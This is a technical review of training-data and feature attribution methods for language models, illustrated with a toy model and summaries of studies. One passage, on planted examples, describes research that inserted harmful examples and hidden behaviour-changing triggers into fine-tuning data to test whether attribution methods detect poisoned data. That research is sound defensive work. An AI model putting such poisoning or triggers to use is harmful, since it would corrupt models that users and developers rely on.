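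The prompts required complete references, which may have encouraged guessing. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication that had appeared in the published literature, so the model had no original to recover. Adjusting for the mix of passages did not change the conclusions. *GhostCite* (2026) found a similarly wide range across 13 models in another test, from 14% invalid references for the best to 95% for the worst.

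A model cannot have learned a fact from a fabricated paper, and it may not have learned it from a real paper that it cites. Topaz and colleagues didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages or whether the models had trained on them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study of 274,000 references that GPT-4o wrote from memory. Between 40% and 50% of the papers existed, and about nine in ten of those were among the most-cited tenth of their field. Such papers appear in many reference lists, so a model can learn to name one without having learned anything from its text.

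## Why explaining an output does not reveal its origin

A model's own account of its sources is often wrong, so investigators have to find them by experiment. Methods for explaining or tracing an output differ in what they change, but most change one thing, keep the rest the same, and observe the effect on the output.

Write the output as f(θ, x), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights. Training computes the weights from a data set D, so the output is really f(θ(D), x). Feature attribution changes x and keeps θ. Training-data attribution changes D, which changes θ, and then runs the new model on the same x. The leave-one-out effect of a record A, for example, is

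effect of removing A = f(θ(D without A), x) − f(θ(D), x)

| Method | What it changes | What stays fixed | What the investigator needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Parts of the input | Weights | The model, sometimes with its gradients | A score for each part |
| Counterfactual explanation | The input, until the output changes | Weights | The model | An altered input |
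| Component attribution | Activations inside the model | Weights and prompt | The model's internals | A score for each component |
| Training-data attribution | Training examples | Input and training procedure | The training data, and either retraining or gradients | A score for each example |
| Context attribution | Passages in the prompt | Weights and question | The model and the full prompt | A score for each passage |

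Context attribution is feature attribution with whole passages as the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists retrieved documents among the units that a method could score for a language model. If an outdated policy page in the prompt caused a chatbot's reply, context attribution can identify that page. It cannot identify the source of a fact the model learned in training, because the training text is not part of the input.

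A provenance record logs what happened at the time without changing anything. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025) count accounts based on such records as explanations too. They call these accounts trace-based because they cover which data a system used and how its developers prepared it.

### Two training sets behind one model

Suppose the targets of records A and B in the small model had both been 3, instead of 2 and 4, with C and D unchanged. The average target of A and B would still be 3, so training would have produced the same weights.

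| | A and B have targets 2 and 4 | A and B have targets 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Score for the input (2, 1) | 7 | 7 |
| Feature scores, zero baseline | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Smallest change that gives a score of 8 | Raise the first number by 1/3 | Raise the first number by 1/3 |
| Score after removing A and retraining | 9 | 7 |
| Score after removing B and retraining | 5 | 7 |

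The explanations are the same in both columns, but the effects of the training records differ. With targets of 2 and 4, removing A would raise the score by 2 points and removing B would lower it by 2. With targets of 3 and 3, removing either record would leave the score unchanged.

A more accurate explanation method would not help. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attribution methods as deterministic functions of the model and the input, and here both are identical. LIME uses randomly altered copies of the input, but with the same copies it would return the same scores. SHAP may also need typical inputs for its baseline, and analysts often take these from the training data. But the two data sets differ only in their targets, not their inputs, so SHAP gives 4.5 and 0.5 both times. Every explanation in the table is faithful to the model, but an investigator could not use any of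 them to determine whether removing A would matter.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines explanation by attribution as a function that takes an input and a model and returns the features, training samples or parameters that contributed most. This definition omits the training data, which the function would need as a third argument to return the right training samples for both columns.

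The case is less clear for large networks than in this example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that different data sets can lead to the same or nearly the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove what a developer trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that in practice the weights do not match exactly and a checker can detect the difference.

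Exact coincidences may therefore be rare in models with billions of weights, and the weights often contain clues about the training data. Membership inference, for instance, is an attempt to determine from a model whether a particular record was in its training set. But a record can be in the training set without influencing the model. With targets of 3 and 3, for example, removing A changes nothing.

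### One training set behind two models

Conversely, knowing exactly which records produced an output may not reveal how the model computed it. Suppose the model was trained on two records, E and F, which both have the input (1, 1). E has a target of 3 and F has a target of 5. The error is smallest when the score for (1, 1) is 4, so any weights that add up to 4 fit equally well.

The starting weights determine which pair of weights gradient descent settles on. The slopes for the two weights are always equal here, so each step changes both by the same amount. Training ends at (3, 1) if it starts from (2, 0), and at (1, 3) if it starts from (0, 2).

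Both models score (1, 1) at 4. Removing E and retraining from the same start raises the score to 5 for both, and removing F lowers it to 3, so the two outputs have the same sources with the same effects. But the feature scores from a zero baseline are 3 and 1 for one model and 1 and 3 for the other. This difference affects the output when the two input values differ. The first model scores (2, 1) at 7, and the second scores it at 5. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for systems that choose a series of actions. Systems with identical behaviour had different feature scores, and their behaviour diverged when conditions changed.

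The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models perform about equally well on the same task. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied it by training neural networks, 100 at a time, on the same data. In separate runs, they varied the starting weights, the order of the examples, which neurons were randomly switched off during training, or all of these together. On the two image data sets, accuracy barely differed between networks, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points.

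They then used four attribution methods to compare the highest-scoring features in pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input. Networks with similar accuracy could rely on different features. On the tabular data, the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement. Apicella and colleagues caution that different feature scores don't conclusively prove that the internal mechanisms differ. They also didn't measure the influence of individual training examples, which may have varied between networks too. The study shows that one training set can lead to several explanations, but the exact match in the effects of E and F comes from the small model.

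Madsen and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. Steerling's fixed list of concepts is partly a response to this. Another training run would still produce different weights, but the resulting model would have to express its outputs through the same concepts.

### The case for a single field of attribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should study feature, component and training-data attribution together. They say the three differ mainly in perspective and share three techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Perturbation methods include occlusion, which removes a feature, leave-one-out, which removes a training example, and causal tracing, which disrupts and restores activations. Researchers have calculated Shapley values for features, training examples and neurons.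 LIME and Datamodels both fit a linear model, but Datamodels fits it to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data.

The overlap is useful in practice because the two kinds of method share some weaknesses and remedies as well as techniques. Leave-one-out can miss the effect of records that interact, just as occlusion can miss the effect of features that interact. In the small model, removing C or D alone changes nothing, but removing both would leave the second weight with no data to set it. TRAK, a training-data method, averages over several trained models, much as SmoothGrad averages over noisy inputs. Zhang and colleagues also point to combinations that seem untried, such as scoring a model's components with second-order slopes, which are common in training-data attribution.

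However, two methods can both use gradients and still measure different things. In the small model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is (3, 1), whichever targets A and B had. GradDot, a simple training-data method, instead takes the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights, one of the score and one of a training example's error. For the input (2, 1), the gradient of the score is (2, 1). The gradient of A's squared error is (2, 0) if A's target is 2, and (0, 0) if it is 3. The dot products are 4 and 0, so a further training step on A would lower the score in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. GradDot can distinguish the two training sets because the investigator has given it A's target.

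Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the three fields compute gradients for different purposes, that the resulting information is complementary, and that one type of attribution is not enough to understand a model. Their case for shared research is sound, but the word "perspective" understates the difference between a score that stays at 7 and one that moves to 9.

Methods that use the same technique to answer the same question may also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 training-data methods on seven language models and five tasks. Methods from the same family represented the examples similarly, but their estimates of influence agreed only moderately.

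### Tracing a feature or a circuit to its training data

Some methods combine the two kinds of question. Feature attribution might show that a classifier relied on a zebra's stripes without showing where it learned about stripes, and training-data attribution might pick out a photograph without showing which part of it mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, score the pixels of the training images instead:

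1. For the test image and each training image, calculate the gradient of the model's error with respect to the weights.
2. Score each training image by the cosine similarity of its gradient to the test image's. A high score means that training on one image should also reduce the error on the other.
3. For the most influential training images, calculate the slope of this similarity with respect to each pixel.

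The result is a saliency map of a training image, and it depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog.

To see what the combination adds, Bacha and George trained a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep. The test images had no squares, and the classifier often classified the sheep in them as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one of these images, which did not reveal the cause, because there was no square in the image to highlight. The combined method picked out training images of sheep with red squares, and its maps highlighted the squares. Running Grad-CAM on a training image might also have revealed the square, but an engineer would have needed a reason to check one.

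Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted pixels had an effect. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with an average value and took one more training step. On average, this reduced the error on the test image by 0.078, whereas keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The gap was statistically clear when they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels. But the network had not already trained on the images used in this experiment, so the result shows that the maps predict the effect of a new training step, without confirming that they identify what the network learned from earlier ones.

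The red square was also easy to see, and the researchers knew about it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested feature attribution, concept vectors and rankings of training examples on models that relied on misleading signals. None of the three was effective when the user didn't know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

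A similar combination links training data to parts of a language model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the origins of induction heads. These are parts of the attention layers that continue repeated patterns: if "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. Chen and colleagues used influence functions, restricted to a head's weights, to estimate which training examples had helped it form. Many of these examples contained highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML.

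They checked the estimates by retraining four small models, with 14 to 160 million weights. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads or weakened them as they formed. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect, and repeating the influential examples made the heads form sooner. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all versions, so the selected examples affected how quickly they formed, but the ability itself seems to have come from the training data as a whole. Even with full access to that data, it may not be possible to trace a component to a short list of texts.

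### Who needs which answer

If the small loan model rejects an applicant at (2, 1), the applicant needs to know that raising the first number by 1/3 would be enough for approval. This advice is correct whichever targets A and B had, and the applicant has no control over the training data. But training records would matter to an applicant who wanted to show that the bank had trained its model on biased decisions.

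An engineer repairing an error usually needs both answers. If A's target of 2 is a typing mistake, feature scores can show that the first number dominates the result, but only the training data can show why that number's weight is too low. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who build or use machine-learning systems at work. The developers saw training data as the main way to improve a model, and one suggested combining training-data and feature attribution for debugging. Those who only used the systems were generally not interested in training data, though this finding comes from two interviews.

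Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 developers using simulated debugging tasks. The developers had no clear preference between seeing the effect of removing an example, relabelling it or giving it more weight, but they preferred seeing ten examples to seeing one. The leave-one-out effect of a single record may therefore not be what an engineer most wants to know.

To check a claim, a reader needs a reliable document that supports or contradicts it. Finding such a document is called corroborative attribution. Finding the cause of the claim isn't enough, because false records also influence a model. For example, if record A's target is wrong, A still lowers the score by 2 points.

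An author seeking payment needs contributive attribution: evidence that their work affected the output. (Whether the law entitles them to payment is a separate question.) Leave-one-out effects could treat authors unfairly. If C and D came from two authors, removing either record alone would change nothing, even though the second weight depends entirely on the two records together. Shapley values would divide the credit equally, so for the input (0, 1) and a second weight that starts at 0, each author would get half of the score of 1. The exact calculation would take too much computation for a large language model, so the author would have to rely on an estimate.

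## Estimating the influence of training examples

The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it and retrain the model. The resulting change is the example's leave-one-out effect. In the small model, removing B lowers the score for (2, 1) from 7 to 5, and removing C or D alone changes nothing. If both C and D are removed, any value of the second weight fits the remaining data equally well. Training from zero weights leaves the second weight at 0, which gives the fit with the smallest weights (the smallest-norm fit), and the score becomes 6.

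Measuring this for every example takes one training run per example, which would be billions of runs for a model such as Steerling. Retraining is also noisy, because random starting weights and a random order of examples change the model even when the data stay the same. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no method can predict this noise from the data, and they remove it by fixing every random choice. The leave-one-out effect then describes what this particular model would have done without the example, not what a newly trained model would do on average.

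### Why A can have either sign

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, gives each training example its Shapley value, where v(S) is the output of a model trained only on the examples in S. With smallest-norm fits, the values for A, B, C and D are 1, 5, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to the full score of 7.

A's value of 1 is the average of two cases. If A is added before B, it raises the first weight from 0 to 2 and the score by 4. If A is added after B, it lowers the weight from 4 to 3 and the score by 2. Leave-one-out measures only the second case, because B is always in the training set when A is removed. So adding A to the other three records lowers the score, but adding it raises the score on average across all the smaller training sets it could be added to.

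Methods differ in whether they report the effect of removing an example or adding it, and in whether they measure the model's error or its output. A reader can't interpret a "positive influence" without knowing these choices.

Data Shapley requires even more computation than leave-one-out because it needs a training run for every subset of the examples, and the small model's four records already have 16 subsets.

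### Replacing retraining with a slope

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Instead of deleting A, imagine gradually reducing its weight in the training error. The formula finds how fast the trained weights start to move and assumes that they continue at that rate until A is gone:

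1. Multiply A's error ℓ_A by 1 − ε, so that ε = 0 keeps A and ε = 1 removes it. Training now minimises L(θ) − ε ℓ_A(θ).
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new weights satisfy ∇L(θ) = ε ∇ℓ_A(θ).
3. Close to the original weights θ*, the gradient of L is approximately H(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, a table showing how fast each slope changes as each weight changes.
4. Solving for the new weights gives θ − θ* ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_A(θ*).
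5. Set ε to 1 and multiply by the gradient of the output f:

estimated effect of removing A = ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_A

The gradient of A's error shows which way removing A would push the weights, and how strongly. The Hessian describes how curved the error is, and its inverse converts the strength of that push into a distance, because the same push moves the weights further where the error is flat than where it curves steeply. The gradient of f then converts the movement of the weights into a change in the score.

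In the small model, the gradient of A's squared error at (3, 1) is (2, 0). The slope of L with respect to each weight rises by 4 when that weight increases by 1, so multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient by 4 and gives a weight change of (0.5, 0). The dot product of this change with the score's gradient, (2, 1), is 1, so the score is estimated to rise by 1.

| Record | True change when removed | Influence estimate | Data Shapley value |
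|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The estimate for A is half the true effect because the Hessian includes the curvature that A contributes. Without A, the slope for the first weight rises by only 2 per unit, so the weight moves twice as far as estimated. This error shrinks as the data grow. If 100 records had the input (1, 0), the estimate would be 99% of the true effect of removing one of them. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates. For removing C and D together, this sum is 0, but the true change is −1.

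### What goes wrong in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that there is only one, and that the error curves upwards in every direction around it. The second and third assumptions fail for records E and F, which share the input (1, 1). Any weights that add up to 4 fit them equally well, so the error is flat along the line of those weights and the Hessian has no inverse. Neural networks usually have many such minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is then undefined.

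Researchers fix this by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related table that never has negative curvature for the usual training errors, and adding a small number λ to its diagonal so that an inverse exists. Adding λ, called damping, also shrinks the estimates. In the small model, λ = 4 would halve the estimate for A again, from 1 to 0.5.

The repaired formula often disagrees with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

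- Retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different minimum, whereas the formula starts from the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- If training had stopped early, retraining to a minimum also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula extends a straight line where the true response curves.
- Software only approximates the inverse.

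In tasks that ranged from classifying images to modelling language, the first three caused most of the disagreement. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It asks which weights θ minimise

Σᵢ D(ŷᵢ(θ), ŷᵢ(θˢ)) − ℓ_A(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

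where θˢ are the weights at the end of training and ŷᵢ is the model's output for record i. D, the Bregman divergence, measures how far an output has moved from its old value. For squared error, it is the squared difference. The formula therefore describes a finished model that partly forgets A while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they were.

This is good enough for finding a mislabelled record. Bae and colleagues argue that it can be more useful than retraining when a network had not converged, because it leaves out the effect of extra training. But an author who wants to know what a model would have written if it had never seen their book needs to know the result of retraining without it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect the method to miss large changes during training, such as the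 formation of complex circuits.

### Shrinking the Hessian and the gradients

A model with eight billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries. Earlier methods avoided building it, but could need thousands of steps for each query, each step taking about as much computation as calculating a gradient. Researchers had used these methods on models with up to 300 million weights before Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion.

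EK-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces these with two tables of a million entries each, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then corrects the curvature estimates along the directions these tables define.

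The program must still calculate a gradient for every training text it considers. Grosse and colleagues let dozens of queries share each of these calculations, and in some searches used word overlap to choose candidate texts. They could still search only part of the training data, and they left out the attention layers and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set).

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025, instead multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter list. These lists roughly preserve the dot products between gradients. TrackStar uses them to estimate the curvature and score the training texts. A developer can save the lists and reuse them for later queries.

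### Learning from random subsets

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the Hessian by training many models on random subsets of the data. A linear model then learns to predict each model's output from a list of ones and zeros that records which examples its subset included. The linear model's coefficients are the influence scores.

For the small model, a fit to all 16 subsets gives a constant of 1.75 and coefficients of 1, 5, 0.5 and 0.5, which match the Data Shapley values. If each subset left out at most one record, the coefficients would be −2, 2, 0 and 0, which are the leave-one-out effects with the signs reversed. The sign of A's coefficient therefore also depends on how much data the subsets leave out.

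Training thousands of models is impractical for large networks. TRAK, from 2023, estimates the same kind of coefficients by treating a trained model as roughly linear in its weights and using gradients compressed by random projection. It averages the results over several models or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

### Following the training run

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up how much each training step on an example should have changed the error on the test input:

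TracIn(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ_z(θₜ) · ∇ℓ_test(θₜ)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of step t, and θₜ are the weights at that point. In practice, the sum runs over a few saved checkpoints.

When TracIn is applied to the small model's score instead of a test error, with the same steps of one tenth as before, it credits C and D with nearly 0.5 each. A's total is about 1.15 after three steps and −1.02 after ten, and it keeps falling although the weights have almost stopped moving. This happens because A and B pull the first weight in opposite directions at every step, and TracIn counts each pull in full even though the rest of training cancels it.

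Unrolling methods do account for later steps. If an example was used at step t of a run with T steps, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that step is

ηₜ ∇f(θ_T) · [ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ] ∇ℓ_z(θₜ)

The product in square brackets shows how the remaining steps shrink or enlarge the change. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. In the small model, each later step shrinks a change in the weights to 60% of its size. If the model trains for long enough, the total for A approaches 1, which is the influence function's estimate.

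The 2024 method SOURCE approximates this calculation by dividing the training run into segments with a few checkpoints each. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the exact slope of the output with respect to each example's weight. It works backward from the final output through the training run, recovering the model's state at each step and adding up each example's contributions across the steps.

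| Method | What it computes | What it stores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Dot products of gradients, added over training | Checkpoints | Every example's gradient at every checkpoint |
| Datamodels | A linear fit to retrained models | Each subset and its output | Many training runs |
| TRAK | An estimate of datamodel coefficients | Shortened gradients from several models | Every example's gradient in every model |
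| EK-FAC | Influence with an approximate Hessian | Two tables per layer, with corrections | Fitting the tables, then every example's gradient |
| TrackStar | Similarity of corrected, shortened gradients | One short list per example | Every example's gradient once |
| SOURCE | An approximate unrolling of training | A few checkpoints per segment | Gradients and curvature in every segment |
| MAGIC | The exact slope through training | Some training states, to rebuild the rest | Three to five times the original training, per output |

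### Testing the estimates by retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well influence scores predict the results of retraining:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for a test input.
3. Predict each output from the influence scores.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs, and average it over many test inputs.

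The LDS doesn't penalise errors of scale. Leaving one record at a time out of the small model's training data gives true scores of 9, 5, 7 and 7. The influence function predicts 8, 6, 7 and 7, in the same order, so its correlation is 1 even though it halves both effects. Predictions from the Data Shapley values would have a correlation of only 0.33, because those values average over much smaller training sets.

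Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by leaving out a random 1% of the data. On a small image classifier, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the other two were wrong by orders of magnitude. Its predictions got worse as the share of data left out rose towards 20%, because a slope is only accurate for small changes.

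These impressive results come from tests that fixed every random choice, and the language models were fine-tuned, not trained from scratch. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth: a small change in an example's weight must not make the slope jump. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense. One solution is to start tracing after a few hundred training steps, but this ignores whatever the model learned in those steps.

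For one test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But unlike the other two, MAGIC repeats almost all of its work for each new output, so a company that wanted to trace thousands of replies would probably find it too expensive.

### Errors from the optimizer and the learning rate

Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with the AdamW optimizer. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each weight's next step. Removing an example therefore changes later steps in ways the formula for plain gradient descent doesn't account for.

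In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a version for AdamW. They compared its estimates with the results of repeating a training run in the same order but without one example. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the new version raised the best rank correlation with those results from 0.48 to 0.84.

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of removing training examples as linear. This error is larger at high learning rates and accumulates over later training steps. For Llama 3.2-1B, the new method's correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.28 at a rate 12 times higher. These methods are therefore most reliable for short fine-tuning at low learning rates, and there is less reason to trust them for the long training run in which a model learns most of its facts.

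In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on three language models. They trained each model for 16 further steps on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects on 64 new passages, and the calculation time on one B200 processor.

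| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW version, all weights | 0.85 (19 min) | too large | too large |
| AdamW version, sample of weights | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 min) | too large | too large |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (14 min) | 0.28 (7.8 h) | too large |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (7 min) | 0.40 (57 min) |
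| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (5 min) | 0.37 (6 min) |

"Too large" means the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed. These correlations aren't LDS values, because each run left out one passage instead of a random share of the data. Three of the five researchers behind the comparison also helped develop the AdamW version, so an independent test would be useful.

Liu and colleagues also ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using four H200 processors. They measured its speed at that size but not its accuracy. EK-FAC scored 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens would take about 11 years. A long run might go faster, since the short test included some fixed costs, and a developer could use more processors, but searching a full training set would still require a lot of computation.

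### Planted examples and reversed influence

Some researchers avoid retraining by planting examples and checking whether a method finds them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a small number of harmful examples to the fine-tuning data of three language models with seven or eight billion weights. On Llama 2, almost none of the ten examples that influence functions ranked highest were harmful. For LESS, which compares gradients adjusted for the optimizer, the figure was 90%.

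Their own method, RepT, got 99.6%. It compares activations and the gradients of the error with respect to them, instead of gradients for the weights. In another test, the planted examples contained a hidden trigger that changed the model's behaviour. No older method got above 25% on any of the three models, while RepT got 100%.

The planted examples were the known cause of the behaviour, so this is a useful test for an engineer looking for poisoned data. But the examples resembled one another, so a method could find them by similarity alone. The test doesn't show whether RepT could predict the effect of removing an ordinary example.

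Another approach works in reverse, training the model briefly on its own output and checking which training texts it then predicts differently. This may work because the influence formula gives the same result when the training example and the output are swapped, provided both gradients are gradients of an error. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two altered copies of the model, one trained towards the output and one away from it, and rank training texts by the difference in error between the copies. The method uses the training texts' gradients only once, to decide how far each weight should move, and not again for each new output.

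Berdoz and colleagues tested the rankings by training the original model for one more step on the highest-ranked texts. With a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, their method's top 20 texts changed the probability of the output by 77% on average. The top 20 from BM25, a search method that matches words, changed it by 68%, TrackStar's by 10% and random texts by 9%. When they used only the top text, BM25 did best. The comparison used TrackStar without one of its corrections, and an extra training step doesn't show what the original training did. They also retrained a model without the top-ranked texts. Removing their method's choices raised the model's error on the output more than removing the other methods' choices did, but they tested this on only four outputs of a very small model.

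### Without the weights or the data

Most of these methods need the model's weights, its training data and often its checkpoints. Users of commercial language models usually have none of these. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested what an outsider can do if they have the training data but not the trained model. The outsider trains a substitute model on the same data and calculates influence scores for that instead.

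Using a substitute model worked well when it had the same general design as the original, even if it was a different size. Substitutes with a different design failed, even when the researchers trained them to imitate the original's outputs. Scores from an untrained network still contained some useful information for someone who knows the design but cannot afford to train a model. These scores may help a developer choose data before training, but they can't reflect anything specific to what the finished model learned.

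The study assumes full access to the training data, because a method can't score examples it isn't given. An outsider who suspects that a model was trained on a particular document can use only membership inference, which doesn't measure influence.

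## Do the traced examples contain the knowledge?

The training texts that state a fact are often not the ones with the highest influence scores. A model that names Warsaw as the capital of Poland presumably learned this from sentences that say so, but those sentences may not have the highest scores. Anyone who has the training data can search it for text that resembles an answer, even without access to the model. This is much faster than calculating influence scores, but it often finds different texts.

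### Ranking by shared words

BM25, the usual baseline for such a search, ranks passages by the words they share with a query. A common version of the formula is

score(D, Q) = Σ_q IDF(q) × f / [ f + k(1 − b + b|D|/L) ]

The sum runs over the words q in the query Q. f is the number of times q appears in the passage D, |D| is the passage's length and L is the average length. The user sets the constants k and b. IDF(q) is larger for rarer words:

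IDF(q) = ln[ 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ]

where n of the N passages contain q. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in 1,000 of them gets 6.9, and a word found in 900,000 gets 0.1. Repeating a word helps less and less. With k = 1.2 and a passage of average length, the fraction in the first formula is 0.45 for one occurrence and 0.89 for ten.

BM25 ignores word order, so "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "Poland is the capital of Warsaw" get the same score. It also doesn't use the model, so it would return the same passages for any model that gave the same answer.

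### Exact matches with OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for exact wording instead. It works with three OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. For each reply, the program follows five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch cannot begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue into another sentence.
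2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long and to contain unusual words. The program keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens in the reply.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the reply together as the query.

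The training data for the largest of the three models contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The program searches them with an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it. It finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search. If the whole phrase isn't there, the longest partial match is next to where the phrase would have been, so the program needs only one lookup for each starting position in the reply. In a test on 98 conversations, replies averaged 458 tokens and the search took about 4.5 seconds.

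In one reply, a model said that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and displayed the documents containing them. For most web documents, the user can also open the original page. In another example, a model solved a competition problem that involved choosing 4 items from 10. The line that calculated the answer, 210, also appeared in the training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorised that line or worked out the answer itself.

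Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply or as evidence that it is true. A match therefore establishes neither contributive nor corroborative attribution. A page might quote the claim about the Space Needle to correct it, and the model might have learned the claim from thousands of other pages that word it differently.

The absence of a match is also weak evidence. A search of the two-weight model's training targets for a 3 would find nothing, even though A and B together produced the weight of 3. Exact matching has a similar problem with code, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on renamed code excerpts of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15. Each renamed variable broke the match,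 and the short pieces that remained appeared in many unrelated files.

### Finding the fact and finding the influence

Researchers have often judged influence methods by whether they find texts that state a fact. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact, but its benchmark scores methods by whether they retrieve texts that express the fact. This scoring is a fair test of a causal method only if models learn facts mainly from texts that state them.

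*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TrackStar, measured separately whether a sentence states a fact and how much it influences the model. The researchers trained a model with eight billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text and chose 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they used several methods to pick ten sentences from a collection of 19.6 million, of which an average of 2.5 stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

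BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding sentences that raised the probability of the answer. Many of the influential texts didn't state the fact. Some contained a common name, and others reinforced the kind of answer that usually follows a particular type of question. The texts that stated the fact and the texts that influenced the answer overlapped more as the models grew and trained on more data, so they may overlap even more in today's largest models.

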